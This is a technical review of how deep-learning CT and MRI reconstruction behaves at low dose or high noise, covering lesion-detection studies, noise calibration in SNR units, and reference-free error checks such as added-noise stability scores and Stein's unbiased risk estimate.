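A CFR below 1 means coarser grain. At 0.8, for example, a typical speck of noise is about 1.25 times as wide.

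Both ratios use the same scan as their baseline, so the ordinary increase in noise at low dose cancels out. A fixed linear filter would give roughly the same two ratios at every dose, so any clear trend comes from how the product processes noisier data.

### How the two products changed

| Measure | PIQE as the dose fell | TrueFidelity as the dose fell |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution (TTF) | Fell substantially | Roughly stable |
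| Noise relative to filtered back projection (NMR) | Fell | Roughly stable with two kernels, fell slightly with the two bone kernels |
| Central frequency relative to filtered back projection (CFR) | Fell with every kernel | Changed little |

At about 16 mGy, PIQE resolved the Teflon insert better than filtered back projection with two of its three kernels. Its 50% frequency was 67% to 84% higher with the body kernel and 73% to 77% higher with the cardiac kernel, but 18% to 21% lower with the lung kernel. TrueFidelity raised the 50% frequency by 4% to 15%, depending on the kernel and strength.

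PIQE's advantage shrank at lower doses. With the body kernel, its low-contrast resolution, measured as the 10% frequency for the acrylic and polyethylene inserts, dropped substantially at doses below about 5 mGy. It still exceeded that of TrueFidelity's standard kernel down to about 2 mGy.

PIQE removed a larger share of the noise at low dose, but the remaining noise was coarser and the edges were blurrier. A hospital that measured only noise would conclude that PIQE worked better at lower doses. Visual ratings may not reveal the problem either. Meier and colleagues cite a test of PIQE on an inflated pig lung in which ratings for small airways stayed favourable at every dose, although the researchers noticed "fine wrinkle-like artifacts" at low doses. Meier and colleagues saw a similar texture in a patient scan at 0.1 mGy.

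These are descriptive results from a phantom, without statistical tests. The evidence for differences between vendors is weaker than the evidence for the trend within each product, because the low, medium and high strengths share names but aren't equivalent, and the image sizes differed. PIQE produced a 1024 × 1024 image, while TrueFidelity and both versions of filtered back projection produced 512 × 512. PIQE's smaller pixels can hold finer detail and grain, which affects its scores at every dose but can't explain why they change with dose.

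The scanners also differed in initial slice thickness. The researchers combined Canon's 0.5 mm slices into 5 mm slices, whereas the GE scanner produced 5 mm slices directly. Averaging ten slices with independent noise reduces the noise by a factor of about 3.2. If GE's network worked on thicker slices than Canon's PIQE did, PIQE's input was noisier at the same dose, which might explain part of its stronger dose dependence. Two of the three researchers receive funding from both vendors.

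### Why a trend does not reveal the training range

A network can change its output as PIQE did without leaving its training range, so PIQE's behaviour doesn't show that the lowest doses lay outside that range. For the one-weight denoiser from earlier, with a true image variance of 1, the best weight was 0.8 at a noise level of $\sigma = 0.5$ and would be 0.5 at $\sigma = 1$. A denoiser trained at both levels, and able to tell them apart, would therefore have an NMR of 0.8 on the cleaner scan and 0.5 on the noisier one, and it would remove more of the signal from the noisier scan. Both changes are correct if the goal is to minimise squared error.

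An NMR that stays constant across doses doesn't prove that a reconstruction is safe either. A denoiser trained only at $\sigma = 0.5$, with its weight fixed at 0.8, has an NMR of 0.8 at every dose, including doses far outside its training range. TrueFidelity's stable results therefore don't show that its training data included scans at 0.68 mGy.

PIQE's NMR fell as the dose decreased, which is weak evidence that the low doses were within its training range. Denoisers with bias terms left much more noise in the image when the input noise exceeded their training range, which would raise the NMR. Meier and colleagues suggest that PIQE's noise suppression increasingly outweighs its sharpening as photons become scarce. A network could learn to do this from training on mixed doses, or a rule could deliberately increase the denoising at low dose. But some networks also oversmooth unfamiliar scans,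 so only information from Canon about the training doses could settle the question. The measured loss of resolution matters to a hospital whatever its cause.

### Missed lesions in better-looking images

A phantom can't show whether a radiologist would miss a tumour. For *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases* (2022), Jensen, Gupta and colleagues scanned 51 people with colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. Each person had two scans in the same breath hold, one at an average of 34.9 mGy and one at 12.2 mGy. Three radiologists read the standard-dose scans reconstructed with filtered back projection and the reduced-dose scans reconstructed with deep learning.

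The radiologists detected 159 of 161 lesions at standard dose and 136 at reduced dose, according to figures that Delfino and colleagues give from the study. Most of the drop came from lesions no larger than 5 mm. The radiologists found 63 of these 65 lesions at standard dose and 47 at reduced dose. They also correctly classified fewer lesions as benign or malignant at reduced dose, 108 against 129. Yet they rated the reduced-dose images higher, at 3.6 out of 5 against 3.4, and the contrast-to-noise ratio of the metastases was also higher in those images, at 3.9 against 3.5.

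Delfino and colleagues point out that dose and algorithm changed together in this study, so it can't establish how much either contributed. *Detection of Colorectal Hepatic Metastases Is Superior at Standard Radiation Dose CT* (Jensen, Wagner-Bartak and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study of similar patients, found a comparable loss without deep learning. Radiologists found 252 of 260 lesions at standard dose, but 212 at a 54% lower dose with iterative reconstruction, a conventional method that reduces noise in repeated steps.

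In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues (2025) separated the two factors. They scanned 44 people with liver metastases at three doses and reconstructed every scan with both iterative reconstruction and the strongest setting of TrueFidelity. Two radiologists read the images without knowing the dose or the algorithm. The table shows how many lesions at least one of them found and the average noise in the liver.

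| | Iterative, 14.2 mGy | Deep learning, 14.2 mGy | Iterative, 7.8 mGy | Deep learning, 7.8 mGy | Iterative, 5.1 mGy | Deep learning, 5.1 mGy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 mm (64 lesions) | 43 | 42 | 32 | 29 | 21 | 16 |
| Over 5 and up to 10 mm (169) | 142 | 142 | 98 | 99 | 81 | 89 |
| Over 10 and up to 20 mm (115) | 104 | 105 | 92 | 99 | 99 | 100 |
| All (348) | 289 | 289 | 222 | 227 | 201 | 205 |
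| Noise in the liver (HU) | 11.2 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 8.1 | 15.4 | 8.8 |

At each dose, the two algorithms did not differ significantly. With both, the radiologists found far fewer small lesions as the dose fell. The deep learning images at 5.1 mGy had less noise than the iterative images at 14.2 mGy, yet the radiologists found 84 fewer lesions in them.

Most of this loss probably occurred because the low-dose scans contained too little information about small, faint lesions. Deep learning made the images smoother without recovering that information. Leaving the training range is a poor explanation for most of the loss, because iterative reconstruction has no training range and its lesion counts fell just as much. The same lack of information probably explains much of the loss in the 2022 study, whose reduced dose of 12.2 mGy was close to the standard dose here.

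The study may overstate the effect of dose because a third radiologist used the standard-dose scans, along with earlier and later imaging, to decide which lesions were real. The low-dose scans also came slightly later, when the contrast agent had faded a little. Neither problem should affect the comparison between algorithms at the same dose.

### Results at very low dose

Some studies favour deep learning. *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection* reports that, at an unchanged average dose of 9.2 mGy, one of two readers found significantly more lesions with the strongest setting of TrueFidelity than with iterative reconstruction. The review *Two Deep Image Reconstructions for a 320-Row CT* describes a study by Zhang and colleagues of children's chest CT at an effective dose of about 0.1 millisieverts (mSv). Deep learning reduced noise by about 64% compared with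 iterative reconstruction, and the images allowed reliable diagnosis of pneumonia and narrowed airways. These conditions usually stand out against air much more clearly than a small metastasis against the liver.

Nguyen, Shiang and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of AI-Denoised Ultra-Low-Dose CT*, simulated scans at 10% and 5% of full dose for 30 trauma patients with a suspected broken hip or pelvis, and denoised them with a commercial network. The effective dose fell from about 20 mSv to 2 and 1 mSv. Four radiologists interpreted 80.8% of the full-dose scans correctly, compared with 78.3% of the denoised scans at 10% dose and 77.5% at 5%. But for the ten patients with subtle fractures, accuracy fell from 57.5% to 45.0% and 42.5%.

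With 40 readings per dose in this group and no hypothesis tests, the decline could be due to chance. The radiologists didn't read the simulated scans without denoising, so the study also can't show whether the network helped. Unlike the radiologists in the liver study by Jensen and colleagues, these radiologists rated the low-dose images lower than the full-dose ones.

Model observers make it practical to test more doses than radiologists have time for. Viry, Monnin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of deep-learning iterative reconstruction combined with high-frequency kernels in CT*, tested TrueFidelity on small calcium cylinders in chest and abdominal phantoms, at doses from 0.2 to 15 mGy. With the lung kernel at 3 and 7 mGy, TrueFidelity's strongest setting gave the highest computed detectability for all six combinations of size and calcium concentration. But at 0.8 mGy, it did 42%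 worse than strong iterative reconstruction for the smallest, faintest cylinder (3 mm wide).

The cause was a loss of contrast. At 0.2 mGy, the strongest setting removed 82% of that cylinder's contrast but only 10% of the contrast of the largest, densest one. Viry and colleagues measured TrueFidelity's TTF at the edge of a 70 mm rod, at 0.8 mGy and above, and it did not show this loss. Scaling the TTF to 1 at zero frequency hides any loss that affects all frequencies equally, and a network may preserve the edge of a large rod while it erases a small lesion. The stable TTF that Meier and colleagues found for TrueFidelity is therefore only weak evidence that it preserves small lesions.

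TrueFidelity's noise reduction was also less stable across doses here. With the lung kernel and strongest setting, noise was 51% of the unprocessed level at 7 mGy and 35% at 0.8 mGy. Viry and colleagues used 1.2 mm slices instead of 5 mm ones, so the network probably had noisier images to process. Noise reduction that seems independent of dose in thick slices may therefore vary with dose in thin ones.

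Calculated detectability can also overstate the benefit of denoising. Poludniowski, Titternes and colleagues (2026), in *Nonprewhitening model observers in the Fourier and spatial domain*, calculated how well a model observer would detect a 2 mm iodine-filled cavity at 4.8 mGy. The strongest setting of TrueFidelity raised the AUC from 0.833 to 0.893 when they used the TTF and noise power spectrum, but only from 0.841 to 0.855 when they applied the observer directly to the pixels of repeated scans. The first calculation assumes that the noise has the same statistical properties throughout the area around the lesion, and strong denoising can make that assumption false. Viry and colleagues may have overestimated the benefit of deep learning because they used a calculation of this kind, although they measured the lesions' contrast directly.

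In *Comparing the detectability of pulmonary nodules on two ultra-high resolution CT scanners*, computed detectability on one scanner rose as the dose fell, but the five radiologists became less confident at lower doses. At 0.4 mGy, their confidence in detecting the fainter simulated nodules on that scanner was too low for clinical use, although it was higher with deep learning than with iterative reconstruction.

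## Measuring the noise before reconstruction

A finished image doesn't reliably show how noisy the scan was, because the network has already changed the noise, as in the smooth low-dose images of the liver study. It is better to measure the noise in the incoming scan and compare it with the network's training range. MRI has a quick way to do this, and *SNRAware* (Xue, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a denoising method built around it. The method keeps the noise in known units from the receiver coils to the network, in both training and use.

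### From noise samples to SNR units

The units come from *Image Reconstruction in SNR Units* (Kellman and McVeigh, 2005). Just before the scan, the scanner records without transmitting radio pulses, so the coils pick up only noise. Kellman and McVeigh collected 7,680 noise samples this way in about 0.2 seconds. According to a simulation in *Comprehensive Quantification of Signal-to-Noise Ratio and g-Factor* (Robson, Grant and colleagues, 2008), that is enough to measure the noise with an error of about 1%.

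The samples give the noise covariance between each pair of coils $i$ and $j$:

$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} n_i^{*}(k)\,n_j(k)$$

Here $n_i(k)$ is the $k$-th noise sample from coil $i$, and the star marks the complex conjugate. The diagonal entries are the noise variances of the coils, and the off-diagonal entries are the noise covariances between pairs of coils.

Whitening then replaces the coils with virtual ones whose noise is independent and has a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the noise in two coils, $n_1$ and $n_2$, has a standard deviation of 1 in each and a correlation of 0.6. The computer can leave the first coil unchanged and replace the second with $(n_2 - 0.6\,n_1)/0.8$, which removes the shared part and scales the rest to a standard deviation of 1. It combines the actual measurements in the same way, so the signal stays consistent with the noise.

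Each later step changes the noise by a known factor, which the software divides out. For example, a standard Fourier transform of $N$ samples multiplies the noise standard deviation by $\sqrt{N}$. The measured noise also needs a correction because the receiver's filter weakens noise near the edges of the frequency band. On the scanner that Kellman and McVeigh used, the correction was to divide the measured covariance by 0.79.

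If every factor is right, the noise in the final image has a standard deviation of 1 and each pixel's value equals its SNR. Kellman and McVeigh compared these values with the variation across 256 repeated scans of a phantom, and the two agreed to within 5%.

### The g-factor

Parallel imaging needs one more correction. Where the coils have similar views of the body, the calculation that fills in the skipped samples has to work from small differences, and this amplifies the noise. The g-factor is the amplification at each pixel beyond the ordinary loss from collecting fewer samples:

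$$\text{SNR}_{\text{accelerated}} = \frac{\text{SNR}_{\text{full}}}{g\,\sqrt{R}}$$

If a pixel has an SNR of 40 in a fully sampled scan, an acceleration factor of $R = 4$ halves its SNR to 20 because the scan collects fewer samples. If $g = 2$ at that pixel, the SNR halves again to 10.

The SNR loss depends on the direction of acceleration as well as the acceleration factor. Kellman and McVeigh scanned a volunteer's heart with fourfold acceleration, skipping lines in either the front-to-back or the left-to-right direction. Front-to-back acceleration reduced the SNR in the wall between the ventricles from 30.9 to 10.5, which corresponds to a g-factor of about 1.5. Left-to-right acceleration reduced it from 39.3 to 19.7, a g-factor of about 1.

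### Training on noise in known units

Xue and colleagues trained their networks on 2,885,236 images from 96,605 series of the beating heart. The 7,590 patients had all been scanned at 3 tesla with twofold acceleration, which adds little noise. To make noisy training examples, the researchers computed realistic g-factor maps for accelerations from 2 to 8 using the calibration lines in the same scans. They then combined a clean image $S$, in SNR units, with artificial noise $n$:

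$$S_n = \frac{S + g_{\text{aug}}\,n}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + 1}}$$

The standard deviation $\sigma$ of the added noise ranged from 0 to 32, and $g_{\text{aug}}$ is a randomly chosen g-factor map. The denominator accounts for both the added noise and the original noise of 1, so the result is back in SNR units apart from the g-factor. Xue and colleagues also randomly filtered the noise to imitate common reconstruction steps, so it varied in texture as well as strength. The network receives the noisy image and its g-factor map.

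Zhang and Guo's identity for scale-homogeneous denoisers contains the same division by the noise level. Here the software does the division before the network runs, so the network doesn't need to be scale-homogeneous. When a scan is noisier, the network receives an image with the usual noise level and a weaker signal.

Xue and colleagues tested 14 architectures, made from two overall designs and seven types of layer, and retrained ten with some of the noise information removed. The table gives the PSNR in decibels for four networks of one design, on 3,000 heart series with simulated noise. These values use a fixed peak of 2,048 noise standard deviations, so they can't be compared with the PSNR values for photographs.

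| Type of layer | Full method | No g-factor map | Unfiltered noise in training | No reconstruction information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNT-large (convolution and attention) | 54.90 | 48.14 | 41.31 | 40.48 |
| Swin3D (transformer) | 53.78 | 49.54 | 42.53 | 41.23 |
| ViT3D (transformer) | 51.75 | 49.89 | 47.91 | 44.00 |
| Conv3D (convolution) | 50.74 | 49.06 | 48.73 | 41.52 |

The networks in the last column saw only magnitude images, without a g-factor map, filtered noise or SNR units.

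The comparison favours the full method, because the researchers made the test noise with the same procedure as its training noise. The fourth column therefore also tests unfamiliar noise texture, since those networks were trained on unfiltered noise and tested on filtered noise. The order of the four networks reverses exactly, so a high score on familiar noise did not indicate robustness to a new texture. CNNT-large, the best with matched noise, lost 13.6 dB, which makes its error almost five times as large, while Conv3D lost only 2.0 dB.

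### Tests on other scans

Xue and colleagues then applied CNNT-large to scans from a 1.5-tesla machine. They had no clean reference, so they added a fixed amount of noise to each scan 64 times and measured how much the output varied. The table shows the resulting average SNR for ten patients with real-time heart scans and five with perfusion scans, which follow a contrast agent through the heart.

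| Scan and region | Mean g-factor | Before denoising | Full method | No g-factor map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time, blood | 4.05 | 13.5 | 70.0 | 22.2 |
| Real-time, heart muscle | 3.95 | 5.8 | 20.4 | 7.4 |
| Perfusion, blood | 1.91 | 24.5 | 74.1 | 70.1 |
| Perfusion, heart muscle | 1.87 | 4.5 | 16.7 | 12.5 |

The g-factor map made a large difference in the real-time scans, where parallel imaging had amplified the noise about fourfold. With the map, the contrast-to-noise ratio between blood and muscle rose 6.5 times in these scans. In the perfusion scans, it rose 2.9 times with the map and about as much without it.

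These gains measure noise reduction and do not show whether the network preserved detail. Averaging each pixel with 26 neighbours would raise the SNR of a flat region by a factor of 5.2, the same gain the network achieved for blood, but would blur small structures. Xue and colleagues report well-preserved detail in one brain scan and one spine scan, but no radiologists rated the images.

The new scans differed from the training data in field strength, sequence and sometimes anatomy. However, their accelerations were between 2 and 5, so their noise was of the kind that the training procedure was designed to cover. The tests therefore support training on a wide, known noise range, but do not show what happens outside it.

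### An MRI check with limits

The main advantage of SNRAware for a safety check is that its training noise range exists as numbers. After the scaling, the noise standard deviation is no longer worth comparing, because it is always close to 1 apart from the g-factor. The signal in SNR units can still leave the range, and so can the g-factor and the texture. A developer or hospital physicist could specify this log for every scan:

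| Quantity to log | Where it comes from | What an unusual value may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of each coil, and correlations between coils | Noise-only measurement | Faulty coil element or outside interference |
| Median and 95th percentile of the g-factor in the organ | Parallel imaging calibration | Acceleration too high, or badly placed coils |
| Median and 5th percentile of the SNR in the organ | Conventional reconstruction in SNR units | Signal too weak or too strong for the training range |
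| k-space filters, partial sampling and interpolation | Scan protocol | Unfamiliar noise texture |

Scanner software can already provide some of these measurements. In *Comparison of four MR carotid surface coils at 3T*, it produced the g-factor maps automatically. SNR needs more care because a common way of combining coils, the root sum of squares, gives a positive value even where there is only noise. Kellman and McVeigh calculated that with 32 coils, a region without any signal would appear to have an SNR of about 8. The logged SNR should come from a complex-valued combination of the coils or be corrected for this bias.

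To set the limits, the developer would compute the same quantities on the training examples, after adding the artificial noise, and use percentiles instead of the extremes. One clean series in the SNRAware article has an SNR of 95.1. With $g = 1$ and no filtering, the added noise could bring it down to about 3, so examples made from this series could have SNRs from about 3 to 95. Xue and colleagues say only that they drew $\sigma$ at random, but if every value was equally likely, half of these examples would have an SNR below 6 and only 5% would be above 50. A scan with an SNR of 80 would then be inside the range, but the network would rarely have seen examples like it. Whether to set the limits at the 1st and 99th percentiles or the 5th and 95th is a matter of judgment, and the developer should publish its choice.

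The limits need to apply to each region of the image. Suppose the lower limit is an SNR of 10, and a fourfold-accelerated scan would have had an SNR of 48 everywhere if fully sampled. The SNR is then 24 near the coils, where $g = 1$, but 9.6 in the centre, where $g = 2.5$. The centre is below the limit, although the average over the whole image might pass.

When a scan falls below the lower limit, the technologist can repeat it with more averages or less acceleration, ideally while the patient is still on the table. If that isn't possible, the radiologist should receive the conventional reconstruction alongside the learned one, with a warning that the network was not trained on comparable data.

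A scan above the upper limit is easier to handle. Its data have little noise, so a conventional reconstruction will often be enough, and a denoiser would improve the image little and could remove some detail. Replacing an unrolled network at high acceleration is harder, because the conventional image may contain aliasing however low the noise is.

Neither limit defines a diagnostically useful image. If a developer includes examples with an SNR of 1.5 in the training data, a scan at that level would pass the check even if noise hid small lesions. A hospital needs a separate minimum SNR, based on what its radiologists can detect.

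### The CT counterpart

CT noise depends on how many photons pass through the patient, so a hospital can't measure it before scanning them. It can instead reconstruct the scan with filtered back projection and measure the noise in that image. The kernel and slice thickness should match those of the network's input.

The simplest measure is the standard deviation in a uniform region, such as part of the liver. *Objective assessment of diagnostic image quality in CT scans* (Hoeijmakers, Martens and colleagues, 2025) reviews alternatives to drawing a region by hand. One of them, the global noise level, computes the standard deviation around every soft-tissue pixel and takes the most common value. Organ edges give much larger values, but too few to affect the result. Other methods subtract neighbouring slices to remove the anatomy, or measure the noise in air.

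*Improved precision of noise estimation in CT with a volume-based approach* explains that noise varies with the density of the tissue and its position in the scanner, so a value from the air outside the patient is comparable only with other values from the same place. In chest scans, using the whole volume of air in the airways instead of a circular region reduced the variability of the measurement by 40% to 53%.

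The log should also contain the dose index, slice thickness and patient size, because they help to explain an unusual value. For a given patient and kernel, the square-root rule for dose applies roughly to slice thickness as well. *Evaluation of fan-beam kilovoltage computed tomography image quality* corrects for the same two factors when comparing scanners. If a protocol normally gives 12 HU at 10 mGy with 3 mm slices, then at 5 mGy with 1 mm slices it should give

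$$12 \times \sqrt{\frac{10 \times 3}{5 \times 1}} \approx 29 \text{ HU}$$

A measured value of 45 HU would be about 1.5 times too high. The most likely reason is a large patient, and checking the recorded patient size would confirm this or rule it out.

Software can record the tube current and image noise for every slice. In *Impact of additional mattresses in emergency CT on the automated patient centering*, a hospital's dose-monitoring system extracted both from phantom scans, although the noise tool was still a beta version.

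The limits again have to come from the training data. For example, this check would flag an ordinary full-dose scan as too clean for the mixed-dose denoiser of Zeng and colleagues. Quality control usually allows noise to differ by up to 10% from the level measured when the hospital accepted the scanner, according to *CT image quality over time*. Checking against that tolerance can reveal a drifting machine, but it reveals little about patients. In *A Benchmark for automatic noise measurement in clinical computed tomography*, Ahmad, Jacobsen and colleagues argue for measuring noise in clinical images because phantoms do not fully represent the variation between patients.

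Noise can match the training data in standard deviation but not in texture, as the sharp-kernel scans showed, so the check also needs a noise power spectrum. One automatic method estimates this spectrum from a uniform part of a single patient's liver, but a small region gives only a rough estimate. A reasonable compromise would be to measure the spectrum in a water phantom for each protocol and the standard deviation in every patient.

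### Problems that leave the noise measurement normal

A noise-only measurement is taken before imaging, so it can't detect later problems. If the patient moves during the scan, the k-space samples become inconsistent with each other, but the thermal noise doesn't change. Kellman and McVeigh note that their method also leaves out physiological noise, such as fluctuations from breathing and heartbeat. To capture these, *Analysis of physiological noise in quantitative cardiac magnetic resonance* also measured the variation across repeatedly acquired heart images.

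Spikes are short electrical bursts that corrupt a few k-space samples and can put stripes across the whole image. The 0.2-second noise measurement will almost certainly miss a burst that occurs during a five-minute scan.

A calibration error is worse because it affects both the network and the check. If a little of the transmitter's signal leaks into the noise measurement and doubles the noise estimate, the scaled image will have a true noise level of 0.5 instead of the intended 1. The network would then probably smooth too much, and the logged SNR would be half the real value. A difference in bandwidth can cause the opposite error. Kellman and McVeigh measured the noise at 130 Hz per pixel and scanned their phantom at 250 Hz per pixel. Without a correction for the difference, their noise estimate would have been 28% too low.

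The outermost k-space samples usually contain little except noise, so they provide a simple cross-check. After whitening, their standard deviation should be close to 1. A different value would suggest a calibration error or interference, and a single very large sample would suggest a spike.

Measuring the noise does not detect unfamiliar anatomy, because every logged noise value can be within its limits even when the scan contains a rare tumour or a metal implant. For the same reason, it does not detect a lesion that the network is likely to erase.

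The check also depends on information that a hospital may not have. Xue and colleagues point out that the noise-only data must be kept for the reconstruction, so their scaling can't be applied to the widely used public fastMRI scans, which come without them. If the vendor has not published a training noise range, the hospital can still log the noise and compare it with the noise in the scans on which it tested the product. However, a scan within that range is similar only to the hospital's test cases and may still be unlike anything in the training data.

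## Repeating the reconstruction with added noise

Measuring the noise shows whether a scan resembles the training data, but not how well the network reconstructed it. Bhutto, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, propose a test of the network itself. The computer reconstructs the scan, adds a little artificial noise to the measurements, reconstructs again and compares the two images. A large difference suggests that the network is reconstructing the scan poorly. The test needs no reference image, but the hospital must be able to feed altered data back into the reconstruction software.

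The first of their two scores is the local Lipschitz value:

$$L = \frac{\|f(y+e) - f(y)\|}{\|e\|}$$

Here $f$ is the network, $y$ the measurements and $e$ the added noise. If $L = 0.5$, the image changed by half as much as the measurements did. In the main tests, the added noise had a standard deviation equal to 5% of the standard deviation of the scan's k-space values. Because this noise is random, $L$ can be far below the amplification of a worst-case perturbation.

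To get the second score, the computer reconstructs the scan four times, adding different noise each time, and measures the variance across the four images.

Bhutto and colleagues propose that the hospital keep the image if $L$ is below a threshold and otherwise reconstruct the scan with another method. To set the threshold, they rank familiar scans by $L$ and remove them one by one, starting with the highest. The average error of the remaining scans falls as scans are removed, and a radiologist decides when it is low enough. Bhutto and colleagues then read the threshold off a plot of the average $L$ of the remaining scans. The highest remaining $L$ would be a better choice, because many of the acceptable scans have values above the average.

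### Telling knees from brains

Bhutto and colleagues tested AUTOMAP, the network that maps k-space directly to an image. They trained it on 50,000 small brain images, using simulated k-space data with 1% noise, and then computed both scores for 5,000 new brain images and 5,000 knee images. A useful score should be higher for the knees, because the training data contained no knee images.

Any threshold correctly flags some share of the knees and falsely flags some share of the brains. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the first share against the second as the threshold varies. The area under the curve (AUC), also used earlier to measure lesion detection, is the probability that a randomly chosen knee scores higher than a randomly chosen brain.

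They also computed the scores with two established methods, dropout and a deep ensemble. For dropout, they ran the network 50 times, switching off a random 25% of the nodes in one layer each time, and compared the results. For the deep ensemble, they compared the results of five separately trained copies of the network.

| Method | AUC using the Lipschitz value | AUC using the variance |
|---|---|---|
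| One network with added noise | 87.77% | 99.94% |
| Dropout | 87.60% | 97.43% |
| Ensemble | 87.92% | 95.29% |

This test has 25 million possible pairs of one knee image and one brain image. Ranking by the variance under added noise put about 15,000 of these pairs in the wrong order, while ranking by the Lipschitz value misordered about 3 million. In their abstract, Bhutto and colleagues attribute the 99.94% to a method based on the Lipschitz value, but their results show that it came from the variance.

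This does not test how the variance responds to unfamiliar noise. The brain images were T1-weighted and came from 3-tesla scanners, while the knee images had other contrasts and came from both 1.5- and 3-tesla scanners. Anatomy, contrast and field strength all differed, and any of them could have raised the scores. A hospital also needs to recognize brain scans that are much noisier than usual, not knee scans, which it can already identify. The 99.94% is no evidence that the variance can detect those noisier brain scans.

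Brightness may also have contributed. The added noise is proportional to the strength of the scan's k-space data, so an image twice as bright receives twice as much noise. Even a network that treats both images alike would then produce four times the variance in the brighter one. This doesn't affect the Lipschitz value, because calculating it involves dividing by the size of the added noise. Bhutto and colleagues normalized the knee images, which may have removed the difference.

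The added noise was also about five times as strong as the noise in training. So even for a familiar brain scan, the second reconstruction may be outside the training noise range, and a high score could reflect the added noise as well as the scan.

### Low scores with large errors

Bhutto and colleagues tested whether $L$ predicts error using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put the scans in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On the familiar brain scans, the correlation between $L$ and the mean absolute error was 0.85 with 5% added noise and 0.81 with 20%. Dropout and the ensemble gave only slightly higher correlations at 5% noise, 0.87 and 0.86, although they require more computation.

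Two U-Nets gave somewhat lower correlations, 0.71 for denoising MRI images and 0.77 for CT with a quarter of the usual views. The CT data were simulated from brain MRI images, so the CT result is weak evidence about real CT noise.

On the knees, the correlation for AUTOMAP was only 0.44. Some knee images had a low $L$ (below 0.6) but a large error (above 0.023). Unlike most of the others, these images were bright and filled the frame. Bhutto and colleagues sensibly suggest using such cases to improve the training data. But a threshold set on familiar brain images would have let these knee images through, even though a hospital would rely on it to catch errors in unfamiliar scans.

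### Why an oversmoothing network looks stable

The denoiser with a single weight $w$ shows that $L$ can be low even when the error is large. It multiplies every pixel by $w$, so it multiplies any added noise by $w$ too, and $L = w$ for every scan.

Suppose the true image has a variance of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A denoiser trained at this noise level has $w \approx 0.99$ and a mean squared error of 0.0099. One trained at a noise level of 1 has $w = 0.5$ and an error of 0.2525 on the same image, about 25 times as large, because it removes half of the signal. With a threshold of 0.6, the rule would reject the more accurate image and keep the less accurate one. A network that always returned a black image would get the best possible score, $L = 0$.

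The four-run variance has the same weakness. For $w = 0.8$, the error of 0.0464 is 0.04 from lost signal plus 0.0064 from noise. The lost signal is the same in every run, so repeated runs with noise of the same strength would show only the 0.0064, or 14% of the error.

The check works better for a network that leaves noise in the image. The toy network described earlier moves every value 3 units towards zero and sets values between −3 and 3 to zero. When its input is pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, almost every output value is zero and $L$ is about 0.05. At a standard deviation of 3, about 32% of the input values fall outside that range, where small changes pass through in full, so $L$ rises to about 0.56. Adding noise could therefore reveal the sudden failure of denoisers with bias terms when the noise is above their training range, but it is much less likely to reveal lost detail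 in a scan with less noise than the training scans.

Physicists can map the same sensitivity pixel by pixel. *Image space formalism of convolutional neural networks for k-space interpolation* (2024) derives a noise variance map from a network's equations, and the map agrees with repeated runs using added noise. *Controlling spatial correlation in k-space interpolation networks for MRI reconstruction* (2025) also computes a g-factor for the network from its derivatives. These maps show how much noise reaches each pixel, but heavy blurring lowers their values just as good denoising does.

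### Estimating the error without the true image

Stein's unbiased risk estimate accounts for lost signal as well as noise. Aali and colleagues used it to train their MRI denoiser, but it can also check a finished network. Suppose $y$ is an image of $n$ pixels with independent Gaussian noise of known standard deviation $\sigma$. The estimate of the mean squared error per pixel is then

$$\frac{\|f(y)-y\|^2}{n} - \sigma^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{div}\,f(y)$$

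This is the earlier formula divided by the number of pixels. The divergence is again the sum of how strongly each output pixel responds to its own input pixel.

For the denoiser with $w = 0.8$ at $\sigma = 0.1$, the noisy image has an average squared value of 1.01. The denoiser removes a fifth of each pixel value, so the first term is $0.2^2 \times 1.01 = 0.0404$. Each output pixel changes 0.8 times as much as its input pixel, which gives a divergence of $0.8n$. The estimate is

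$$0.0404 - 0.01 + 2 \times 0.01 \times 0.8 = 0.0464$$

This equals the error calculated earlier from the true image. For an untouched image, the estimate is $0 - 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.01$. Comparing the two estimates shows, without a reference image, that this denoiser adds more error than it removes.

Stein's estimate is useful here because it doesn't require the scan to resemble the training data, but it does require the correct noise level. If a calibration error doubled the measured $\sigma$ to 0.2, the estimate would rise from 0.0464 to 0.0644 for the denoiser and from 0.01 to 0.04 for the untouched image.

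### Using added noise to find the divergence

Calculating the divergence exactly is impractical for a large network. *Training Deep Learning Based Denoisers without Ground Truth Data* (2018) credits Ramani and colleagues with a shortcut that needs only one extra run:

$$\mathrm{div}\,f(y) \approx b^{T}\,\frac{f(y+\varepsilon b) - f(y)}{\varepsilon}$$

Here $b$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every pixel and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. The formula multiplies the change in each output pixel by the noise added to the same pixel, then sums the products. If an output pixel also responds to noise in a neighbouring pixel, the response contributes a product of two independent random numbers, which averages to zero.

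For the one-weight denoiser, the formula gives 0.8 times the sum of the squared noise values. The squared values average 1, so the result is close to $0.8n$. In a 256 × 256 image, a single run would typically be off by about 0.6%. Metzler, Mousavi and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning with Stein's Unbiased Risk Estimator*, also found one run sufficient for large images, with $\varepsilon$ set to a thousandth of the largest pixel value.

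For a denoiser, the same pair of reconstructions could therefore give both the Lipschitz value and Stein's estimate if the added noise is small. The Lipschitz value uses only the size of the change between the two reconstructions, while the divergence in Stein's estimate also depends on whether that change aligns with the added noise.

The estimate is an average over many pixels, so it can miss the loss of a small lesion. Suppose a network erases a lesion of 50 pixels whose contrast equals $\sigma$. This adds less than $0.001\sigma^2$ to the average error of a 256 × 256 image, but the estimate typically varies by about $0.006\sigma^2$ because of random noise in the scan. Even within a patch of 48 × 48 pixels, the erasure would add about $0.022\sigma^2$, still less than the random variation of about $0.029\sigma^2$.

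### Stein's estimate in accelerated MRI

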